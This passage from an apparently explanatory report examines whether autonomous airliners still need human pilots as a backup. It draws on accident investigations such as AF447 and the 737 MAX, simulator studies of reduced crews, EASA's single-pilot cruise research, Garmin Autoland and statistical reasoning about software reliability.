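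Investigators may also blame pilots for accidents that began with something else. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the FAA, points out that pilots are often the last line of defence. An investigator who works backwards from the crash therefore reaches their actions first. On Air France Flight 447, the airspeed readings failed and the crew then mishandled the aircraft. That counts as pilot error, but an aircraft with no pilots would have lost its airspeed readings too, and would have survived only if its software had handled the failure better than the crew did.

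*Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* reports that unreliable airspeed can still confuse highly skilled pilots, despite the training and checklists that airlines have introduced. Other errors come from the way people and automation share the work. *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, by a working group that the FAA and the industry set up to study this, reviewed 26 accidents. Pilots made errors in flying by hand in over 60% of them and selected the wrong autopilot mode in 27%. An aircraft without pilots would have no crew to misunderstand its autopilot. But the group chose accidents that involved flight-path control, so the percentages do not apply to accidents in general.

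The biggest gap in the data is the accidents that did not happen. Holbrook and colleagues compare it to a problem from the Second World War, when analysts plotted the bullet holes on bombers that had returned and proposed adding armour where the holes clustered. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Aviation has the opposite gap, because investigators examine the few flights that go wrong and learn little about what crews did on the millions that ended safely.

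### NASA's search for what goes right

Holbrook and colleagues looked for ways to fill this gap. They interviewed airline pilots and airport tower controllers about how they dealt with routine disturbances, and sorted the answers into four abilities: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. They then searched flight recordings for signs of the same behaviour. In one recording, the pilots reset their target speed early, which kept them from being too fast at 1,000 feet. The researchers also mapped where crews leaving Barcelona tested their control surfaces while taxiing, to see how pilots fit tasks around their workload.

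The pilots and controllers could describe specific cases, and the recordings contained traces of these strategies. However, the recordings showed what pilots did but not why, so the researchers still needed the interviews. The researchers also found that crews seldom report such behaviour, because they regard adapting to disturbances as part of the job. Existing reporting systems have no regular way to collect it.

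In an earlier analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, crews fully followed the published heights and route for their arrival on only 12.4% of flights. Some of the others may have been avoiding storms, but the data did not include the reasons. An autonomous airliner that could only follow the published arrival would therefore be unprepared for most of these flights.

Holbrook and colleagues call any safety prediction for autonomous systems "incomplete and inherently suspect" if it leaves out how people contribute to safety. That is a fair criticism of Uber's reasoning. But their study aimed to develop methods and does not estimate how many accidents pilots prevent, so it does not show that pilots prevent more than they cause. It also examined individual pilots and controllers, not crews, and used data the team could obtain quickly.

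### How often pilots deal with malfunctions

The closest thing to such an estimate comes from *line operations safety audits*, in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group obtained summaries of audits covering 9,155 flights worldwide. The observers noted an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights, where the group defined a threat as something that can complicate a flight and might reduce its safety margins.

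Later writers made the claim stronger. Holbrook and colleagues cited the group when stating that 20% of flights have malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention". The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, wrote in 2024 that pilots intervene to manage malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. But the original figure does not show how many malfunctions were dangerous, or how many would have led to an accident if the crew had done nothing.

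A NASA team then used the figure to compare rescues with errors. In NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the union's magazine, the team noted that the world's jets had completed about 629,000 flights for every accident between 2007 and 2016. It concluded that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The arithmetic appears to be

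629,000 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 157,000,

where 0.2 is the share of flights with a malfunction and 0.8 is the share of accidents involving human error.

This comparison treats every malfunction as an accident that pilots prevented. If one malfunction in 1,000 would otherwise have caused an accident, pilots prevented 157 accidents for each one involving human error. If the proportion was one in a million, they prevented about one accident for every six involving human error. The two counts are equal at one in 157,000, but no one has measured the true proportion.

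The audits are better evidence of how much ordinary work the automation would have to take over. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned and entered it into the flight computer, and almost 60% met adverse weather. Crews changed their plans for traffic, storms and busy airports as well as for malfunctions. An autonomous airliner would have to make these changes on nearly every flight, and it could make a mistake each time.

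The working group's other data don't provide the missing rate either. Malfunctions played a part in more than half of the 20 major incidents it reviewed and in 15% of the 26 accidents, or at least ten incidents that crews contained and about four accidents. The true failure rate for pilots must be much lower than the nearly 30% these counts imply, because a malfunction that a crew handles easily never becomes a major incident.

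### Two pilots, one pilot and a pilot who is resting

Simulators avoid this problem because researchers can cause the same failure many times and record what each crew does. NASA and the FAA ran the largest such experiment described here, with 36 pilots from five airlines paired into 18 crews. They flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, with storms along the route and a live controller on the radio. Some flights had the usual two pilots and some had only one. On others, one pilot rested, unable to see or hear the cockpit, and could not return until two minutes after the failure. This last arrangement resembles the one-pilot cruise flights that manufacturers have proposed and EASA has studied.

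The researchers tested six kinds of failure and published separate papers on several of them. One failure was a hydraulic leak that disconnected the autopilot in use. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, describes another, in which a generator failed and the aircraft began switching off electrical equipment to save power. Each failure occurred on 18 flights, six with each type of crew.

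| | Two pilots | Second pilot resting | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydraulic leak** | | | |
| Average time to start the right checklist | 0.9 minutes | about 3 minutes | about 3 minutes |
| Average safety rating by the pilot flying (1 is best, 7 is worst) | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| **Generator failure** | | | |
| Ran the most important checklist before landing | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Lost cabin pressure | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
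| Average safety rating by the pilot flying | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| **Landed safely, both failures** | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

During the hydraulic leak, two of the pilots flying alone lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One wanted to hold altitude but selected the wrong autopilot mode, and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other worked through checklists while the aircraft descended 12,000 feet over nearly ten minutes with nobody actively flying it. Controllers had cleared the descent, but the pilot had not expected it.

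A returning pilot did not always solve the problem. One captain came back to find the checklist already open, assumed that the first officer had completed the first items, and missed two steps. One of the missed steps was switching off a pump that could have burned out or started a fire. Two-pilot crews also made serious mistakes. After the generator failure, two of the six crews never ran the checklist for disconnecting the damaged generator, and two lost cabin pressure. Some pilots said that in a real aircraft they would have felt the pressure change in their ears.

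The other failures included unreliable airspeed, a fuel leak and a rudder that trimmed itself to one side. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018), an account of the whole experiment, reports that all types of crew made errors, and that pilots flying alone made more than crews with a resting pilot. Pilots generally rated single-pilot flight unacceptable during failures, but everyone landed safely.

The researchers concluded that anything less than two pilots would require a significant redesign of the automation. The results support this for the 737's present cockpit, but six flights of each type is a very small sample. If the type of crew made no difference, two-pilot crews would do at least this well on the generator checklist about one time in five by chance. The landings are even weaker evidence of how often crews fail to recover. Twelve safe landings by single pilots rule out, with 95% confidence,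 only a loss rate above about 22%, so the experiment could not distinguish crews that fail one time in 100 from crews that fail one time in ten.

The study also compared two pilots with one, but did not test flights without a pilot. A second pilot helped most by sharing the workload, which software might also do. The automation in the simulator could not diagnose the failures or run the checklists, so the results are weak evidence about an aircraft designed to do both.

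### US Airways 1549 and the losses on the other side

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of birds after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost thrust. The captain landed the A320 on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave a better chance of survival than trying to reach an airport. It also judged that the aircraft's automatic limit on angle of attack had "played a positive role", so both the pilots and the engineers deserve credit for the rescue.

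Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 accidents in which pilots had prevented the worst outcome, including Qantas Flight 72. They chose the cases because the crews did well, so we cannot infer from them how often pilots rescue a flight. They also compared five flights on which both engines stopped, and found that the outcomes differed greatly, partly because of what the crews did. The chance that pilots fail to recover evidently varies, rather than being a fixed number such as one in 100. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, found that experience and time pressure affected how well crews coped in five well-known accidents. Two of the five were the 737 MAX crashes, in which automation caused the emergency and the pilots could not recover.

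Some flights count both for and against pilots. In 2001, the crew of Air Transat Flight 236 responded to a fuel imbalance by feeding fuel towards a leak they had not recognised. Both engines stopped over the Atlantic, and the crew glided to a safe landing in the Azores. Sarter and colleagues count the flight as a rescue, but software that had detected the leak might have avoided the emergency.

In other accidents, the pilots created the danger and did not save the flight. In 2004, a Pinnacle Airlines crew climbed to 41,000 feet using an autopilot mode that let the speed fall too low, and crashed near Jefferson City, Missouri. A simple minimum-speed rule in the software would probably have stopped the climb.

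Pilots have also crashed airliners deliberately. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Such acts are rare. Wilson (2016), in *Inadvertent Errors*, reports that suicide caused less than 0.3% of 2,758 fatal civil aircraft accidents in the United States over ten years, and none of the suicides involved an airline flight. If a pilot deliberately crashed one airliner somewhere in the world every ten years, the rate at 2025's level of flying would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. This is less than 2% of the present fatal accident rate but slightly above the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. Removing the pilots would remove this risk, though an attacker who gained control of the software might endanger many aircraft at once.

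### Whether automation could now make the same rescues

A computer could handle much of the decision-making that the captain of Flight 1549 faced. Software could continuously calculate how far the aircraft can glide and which runways it can reach, without the delay that surprise causes in a pilot. Choosing the river would be harder only if the designers had restricted the software to runways, in which case it might have headed for an airport it could not reach. Engineers who know about Flight 1549 can add rivers to the list of possible landing sites and test the result in a simulator.

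A computer has landed an airliner by a method that once seemed to depend entirely on human improvisation. In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where 185 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. The NTSB judged that pilots could not be trained for the manoeuvre. Yet in 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, a similar three-engined airliner, with a computer steering it by engine thrust alone.

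NASA built that system after the accident had shown the need for it, whereas the crew of Flight 232 worked out their method in the air. In 2023, Sarter and colleagues expected four kinds of problem to need pilots for the foreseeable future: structural damage from hidden faults, unexpected behaviour caused by software faults, problems the designers had not planned for, and floods of simultaneous alerts. Part of their evidence was an image classifier that mistook an apple for an iPod when someone stuck an "iPod" label on it. That failure is a poor guide to what newer AI can do, but the four kinds of problem are still useful for deciding what a manufacturer should test.

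Such tests need not be very large. Suppose that pilots save an aircraft once in 100,000 hours and are responsible for 60% of fatal accidents, as in the first row of the earlier table. A manufacturer could allot half the permitted accident rate to failed rescues and half to accidents the automation causes. The automation could then fail in about 0.22% of rescues. By the 3/T rule, about 1,330 successful rescues in a row would show this with 95% confidence. A simulator could run that many in days, but the emergencies would have to be a representative sample of those pilots now handle, including kinds nobody has yet seen.

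The other half of the allowance would take far longer to check. The automation would be allowed to cause at most one fatal accident in about 44 million flight hours, and showing directly that it meets this limit would take 133 million flight hours without such an accident.

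## Deciding whether a human backup covers what tests missed

A backup pilot covers the situations that tests missed only if the pilot would save the aircraft in them, and nobody has tested that. Many people still want an autonomous airliner to carry a pilot, because nobody can test the aircraft in every situation. Safety assessments had counted on crews to respond correctly to the failures involved in the crashes of Air France Flight 447 and two Boeing 737 MAXs. But the proposed replacements for pilots have even less evidence behind them. In June 2025, a study for EASA concluded that nobody could yet show that flying with one pilot during cruise was as safe as flying with two.

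### What a backup pilot has to do

People do sometimes cope with emergencies that no designer foresaw, as the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 did when they steered with engine thrust. A backup has to do this reliably, though, and each rescue depends on six conditions:

- The pilot notices that something is wrong.
- The pilot understands what it is.
- There is enough time to act.
- The pilot still has the necessary skill.
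- The pilot has the authority to act, and the controls respond.
- The fault has not also corrupted the information the pilot relies on.

If each condition held in 99% of emergencies, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 94% of emergencies (0.99⁶). If each held in 95%, all six would hold in about 74%.

Even an imperfect backup would greatly reduce the testing needed. If pilots rescued 99% of the aircraft that the automation would otherwise crash, the automation could fail once in 10 million hours instead of once in a billion. By the 3/T rule, engineers would need 30 million failure-free hours instead of 3 billion. If pilots rescued only 94%, they would need 180 million. These rescue rates have to be for emergencies the automation cannot handle, which are likely to be harder than average for pilots too.

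### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes several of these conditions harder to meet. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the tasks that were too difficult to specify and the job of watching the machine.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the correction is no longer enough, so the operator may not learn of the problem until it is severe.

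Skills fade without use, and understanding a system's current state takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A pilot who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation.

Pilots get less practice at taking over as automation improves. If the automation hands over control once in 100,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will face a real handover on average once in 125 years, so almost every pilot who faces one will be doing it for the first time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators can provide much of that practice, but only for failures that somebody has thought to program.

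### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without their normal protection against stalling.

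According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the co-pilot who was flying then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew no longer understood the situation. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

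The crew noticed the problem at once, and the aircraft still responded to the controls, but the pilots did not understand what was happening. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed in the cruise or for flying by hand at high altitude. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, misled them by disappearing and reappearing, sometimes with a command to raise the nose. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the right response, could therefore make the warning start again.

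The safety assessment had graded the loss of airspeed readings as major, two grades below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would quickly diagnose the problem and, if necessary, hold a suitable pitch and thrust. The BEA concluded that the accident did not support this assumption.

The accident also shows that a second or third person is not always an independent backup. All three pilots saw much the same displays and heard the same warnings, and none identified the stall.

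### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack became too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and it could act again after the pilot had corrected it. In October 2018, a false reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board.

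Boeing had graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and stop it. They could pull back on the control column, correct the tail with its electric switches, and then turn off the electric system that moved the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (NTSB, 2019) examines this reasoning. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House of Representatives committee, 2020) gives further evidence. The last row of the table draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

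| | Assumed or tested beforehand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 4 seconds | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic |
| What the crew would notice | The nose dropping, a heavier control column and a moving trim wheel | The same, plus a false stall warning and disagreements between airspeed and altitude readings |
| What the crew would do | Correct the tail and, if necessary, turn off the electric system | The Lion Air crew corrected it more than 20 times without turning the system off; the Ethiopian crew turned it off but could not then move the tail by hand |

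Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail as MCAS would, but did not include the false sensor reading that would activate MCAS in service. The test pilots therefore never had to find the problem among several alarms, many of which the same faulty sensor would also set off.

The crews were also limited in what they could do. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The flight recorder indicates that the electric trim system then came back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

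The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. They had an extra pilot in the cockpit, and they turned off the electric system and reached their destination. In its comments on the Ethiopian investigation, the NTSB argued that the crew in that crash could have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time. That may be true, but a safety assessment requires an estimate of how often crews will succeed, not just evidence that they can.

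Boeing's fix relies less on the pilots. The revised software compares the readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

### EASA's study of one pilot in the cruise

Manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a research project, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, to assess whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty throughout. The project included surveys, literature reviews and two simulator experiments. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings the results together.

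European rules already allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new arrangement would leave the other pilot alone for two hours or more at a time.

One experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator examined fatigue, boredom and *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The crews handled an engine fire no worse after a rest period was cut short than at other times. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test was easier than one in which the fire wakes the pilot.

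*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the other experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In one, a passenger became steadily more ill on a flight to Buenos Aires. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession over the North Atlantic. The captain was always the resting pilot, and was not supposed to act or join in decisions for 15 minutes after the call to return.

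The lone pilots ran the hydraulic checklists correctly but chose where to land less reliably. In eight of the 18 flights, the first officer began a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in four of those eight the crew later corrected the choice of airport. One first officer chose Lisbon despite a strong tailwind on the only runway direction in use, and noticed the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain.

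Waiting for the captain also had drawbacks. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, moving farther from the alternatives in Britain despite a warning to land as soon as possible. In the debriefings, captains said they would always want to be involved in a diversion because they were responsible for the flight. A lone first officer may therefore have the skill to divert but hesitate because they are unsure they have the authority.

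Five of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule in the medical scenario and six broke it in the hydraulic one, often by helping with landing calculations. They were alert because they had spent the rest period in a briefing room or coffee bar. A captain who had just woken from deep sleep might be as eager to help but much less able to. The literature the project reviewed suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes and that people judge their own recovery poorly.

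Nine crews are too few to measure a failure rate, and the researchers did not try to measure one. They also did not run either A350 scenario with two pilots on duty throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of the mistaken diversions a normal crew would have made.

### Incapacitation, cross-checking and the missing details

With two pilots on duty, each can take over if the other falls ill. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American accident data from the 1980s. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, there were 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. With only 51 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), but the contrast with single-pilot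 flights is large.

Partial incapacitation is more common than complete incapacitation and harder to detect. In the project's survey, crew members reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure probably includes severe tiredness, and the pilots who chose to answer may not have been typical. In an older simulator study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtle case. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cameras can look for drooping eyelids, and a system can prompt the pilot to press a button at intervals, but neither would reliably detect confusion. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would usually notice a problem later than a pilot in the next seat.

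A sudden loss of cabin pressure is a particularly difficult case because, at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, recognise the danger and put on a mask. If the pilot flying also failed to put on a mask, nobody would be able to fly the aircraft.

Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that fully replaced a second pilot's cross-checking. During the A350 experiment, one pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot while dealing with the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because another warning sounded. Software could check some predictable actions, such as a pilot's choice of which pump to switch off, but checking whether a diversion made sense would be harder.

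The report concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This is weaker than a finding that eMCO would be less safe, partly because the researchers could not examine some of the proposed remedies. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among the organisations the project consulted. Yet manufacturers did not provide details of the systems that would monitor the pilot or help a returning pilot catch up, so the researchers could not estimate how well they would work. Companies may have commercial reasons for withholding these details, but a regulator cannot count equipment towards a safety case if nobody outside the company has assessed it.

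### What pilots, manufacturers and regulators want

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits already automate most of the work during cruise, and that new systems, procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* names Airbus and Dassault as supporters of letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, with stricter experience and health standards. EASA had already rejected proposals to fly large jets with one pilot for the whole flight by 2030, calling them unrealistic.

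Pilots' associations oppose both arrangements. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an August 2025 paper for ICAO, the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argue that the proposals are meant to cut labour costs and solve no safety problem. They want automation to support two pilots rather than replace one of them. In December 2026, the ITF joined the pilots' campaign for two people at the controls, which it announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

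Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that are cheaper to crew and the unions represent the people who would lose work. They also disagree about how safe eMCO must be. EASA's project examined whether it could be as safe as today's flights, while the federations say that any change to the two-pilot standard must improve safety, so a design that only matched today's accident rate would not satisfy them.

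Regulators have become more cautious. In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study, AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted to focus first on "smart cockpit" technology that reduces the pilot's workload. The rulemaking task that was originally meant to introduce eMCO now covers smart cockpits, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists it as on hold. *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* (Dubois) suggests that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for the coming years.

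Two decisions in 2026 went further towards keeping people in the cockpit. In May, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended that airlines keep two authorised people there at all times, a policy it had relaxed in 2016. The second person may be a flight attendant, who would open the door and raise the alarm but not fly. One event behind the change was a 2024 Lufthansa flight on which the co-pilot fell ill while the captain was out of the cockpit. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying for about ten minutes until the captain got back in.

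In September, the FAA withdrew an exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the exemption had lasted 40 years and that its withdrawal affected about 1,250 aircraft. The FAA withdrew it because of widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents, according to *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), a German news report. These are small, older jets, so their record is weak evidence about a new airliner, but it shows that operators may ignore the conditions on which an approval depends.

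### A supervisor on the ground

The backup could also be on the ground. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-seat electric air taxi with no pilot on board. It plans to have a supervisor on the ground watch up to three aircraft. The supervisor can give an aircraft commands, such as an order to divert, but does not steer it. Smoke or a loss of cabin pressure that might disable a pilot on board would not affect the supervisor, and a colleague can easily take over from them.

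A remote supervisor can help only while the radio link works. Suppose the link is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If link failures and emergencies were independent, the supervisor would be unreachable in one emergency in 1,000. But an electrical fault could cause an emergency and also cut the link, so the true proportion could be higher. The aircraft must therefore be able to continue and land by itself. Even with a working link, a supervisor might take too long to understand a problem that had to be solved in seconds.

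Sharing one person among several aircraft has a similar weakness. If each of three aircraft needs the supervisor's full attention 1% of the time, and their problems are independent, then when one needs help there is only about a 2% chance that at least one of the other two does as well. But a thunderstorm over the city or a failure of satellite navigation could affect all three at once.

A supervisor is more useful for slow decisions, such as choosing an airport after a warning over the ocean. The supervisor may have minutes to consult weather reports, engineers and other pilots while the aircraft flies safely. For failures that allow only seconds, the manufacturer would have to show that the automation is safe enough without the supervisor. An airliner might also have to fly for hours without a link to the supervisor, whereas an air taxi on a short flight can land within minutes.

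### Garmin Autoland, a machine that backs up the pilot

Garmin Autoland reverses the usual roles, with a pilot flying the aircraft and the machine taking over if the pilot cannot continue. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020, for the Piper M600, a small single-engine turboprop.

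Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the low pressure triggered Autoland, which landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The system announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that both pilots had remained able to fly. They had left the system on because of the mountains, the icing and their uncertainty about what else might have failed.

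One success is a good demonstration but almost no evidence of reliability, because it rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. The case also shows that the machine and the crew can back each other up, since the pilots were watching and could have switched Autoland off.

A backup of this kind is much easier to test than an autonomous airliner. Rutten and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation in airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, which is roughly the risk per hour. If an aircraft had one such pilot, the automatic backup would have to fail in no more than one case in 1,000 to bring the combined risk down to

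10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

By the 3/T rule, 3,000 successful tests in a row would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that an automated backup fails in at most 1 in 1,000 pilot collapses. This calculation leaves out partial incapacitation and collapses seconds before landing, when the machine may not have time to take over. Engineers can describe most of the situations an automated backup will face, because the aircraft is usually working normally when a pilot collapses. A human backup for an autonomous airliner would instead have to handle the failures that engineers did not foresee.

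### Whether an airliner needs a human backup

Because testing is incomplete, something else must keep the aircraft safe when the main system fails, and the designers of that backup must show how often it works. The backup does not, in principle, have to be a person. A simpler computer or a runtime monitor could do the job in some emergencies. But people's abilities do not come from the aircraft's written requirements, so they may cope when those requirements are wrong. That advantage is hard to reproduce, though nobody has measured how often people do cope in such cases.

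The evidence available at the end of 2026 better supports keeping two pilots. Airliners with two pilots have about one fatal accident per 13 million flight hours, a rate that reflects both the accidents pilots cause and those they prevent. No airliner without pilots has a record to compare with this.

That record would not automatically apply to a pilot who only watched an autonomous airliner. Today's crews take off, talk to controllers, change the route and deal with small faults on ordinary flights, which keeps them in practice. If automation did all of this, a pilot with the same licence would have much less recent experience and might be alone in the cockpit.

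To count on such a pilot, a manufacturer would have to test the takeovers. Showing with 95% confidence that pilots recover the aircraft at least 99% of the time would require about 300 successful takeovers in a row, in a representative set of emergencies. The pilots would have to be bored, out of practice and not expecting a failure. Since a test can fully surprise each pilot only once, the manufacturer would need about 300 pilots. NASA's experiment had 36, and the A350 experiment had 18.

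## Introducing autonomy in stages and learning from service

A manufacturer that cannot prove an autonomous airliner safe in advance could begin with flights on which a crash would do the least harm, and expand as safe hours accumulate. The mathematics supports this plan for software that very probably has no dangerous fault, because each period without a failure justifies a longer period of operation. The support is much weaker for software that learned from data, changes often or moves to new routes. Somebody also has to bear the risk of the early flights, when there is little service experience.

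### Starting where a crash costs least

A cautious programme might begin with a small cargo aircraft carrying a safety pilot who watches the automation and takes over if it goes wrong. The operator would later remove the pilot, add aircraft and routes, and eventually carry passengers. Garmin Autoland also began in small aircraft, though only as an emergency backup.

Suppose the automation would crash an aircraft once in 100,000 flight hours. The expected number of crashes in 10,000 hours is then 0.1. On an airliner carrying 150 people, that could mean 15 expected deaths. On a cargo aircraft with nobody on board, only people on the ground are at risk. If one crash in ten killed one of them, the expected number of deaths would be 0.01, or 1,500 times fewer.

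These early stages do more to protect people than to inform engineers. A turboprop carrying parcels between country airfields flies lower and slower than an airliner, meets different weather and traffic, and would probably run different software, so its hours of safe flight are weak evidence about an airliner's safety.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

An analyst who starts from ignorance can give a system that has run without failure only an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Careful development and checking justify more confidence, but they rarely justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the analyst states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic answer.

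Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, applied this to a single belief, the probability that software has no dangerous fault. Suppose this probability is 90%. The other 10% could be spread over failure rates in any way, but they proved that the worst case puts all of it on one rate, λ. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t₀ hours is then

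(0.9 + 0.1e^(−2λt₀)) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λt₀)).

The table shows the result for different values of λ when the software has already run for 1,000 hours.

| If the software has a fault, it fails on average once in | Chance of another 1,000 hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | almost 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 97.5% |
| 1,400 hours | 97.4% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.1% |
| 100,000 hours | 99.9% |

A fault that caused frequent failures would almost certainly have appeared already, and one that causes very rare failures probably won't appear in the next 1,000 hours. The most dangerous fault lies between these extremes, so the worst-case chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours is about 97%. An assumption that seems pessimistic can lead to overconfidence. An analyst who assumed that any fault would cause a failure every 100 hours would be almost certain that the software was perfect after 1,000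 hours without a failure.

The 97% holds for any t₀, as long as the next period is no longer than the last. For a period ten times as long, the worst-case chance is 93%, compared with 9% for an analyst who starts from ignorance. For still longer periods, the worst-case chance falls towards 90%, the probability that the software had no fault to begin with.

Strigini and Povyakalo point out that 90% confidence in flight software would be enough to meet the verbal requirement that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the life of an aircraft type. Because the other 10% might include software that fails on one flight in 100, they would also want evidence that a faulty version fails rarely, though the evidence would not need to show a rate as low as once in a billion hours.

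The 90% is hard to establish. A company might cite the record of earlier products developed by the same process, or the share of faults that its checks usually catch. But nobody knows for certain that the earlier products had no faults, or how many faults the checks missed.

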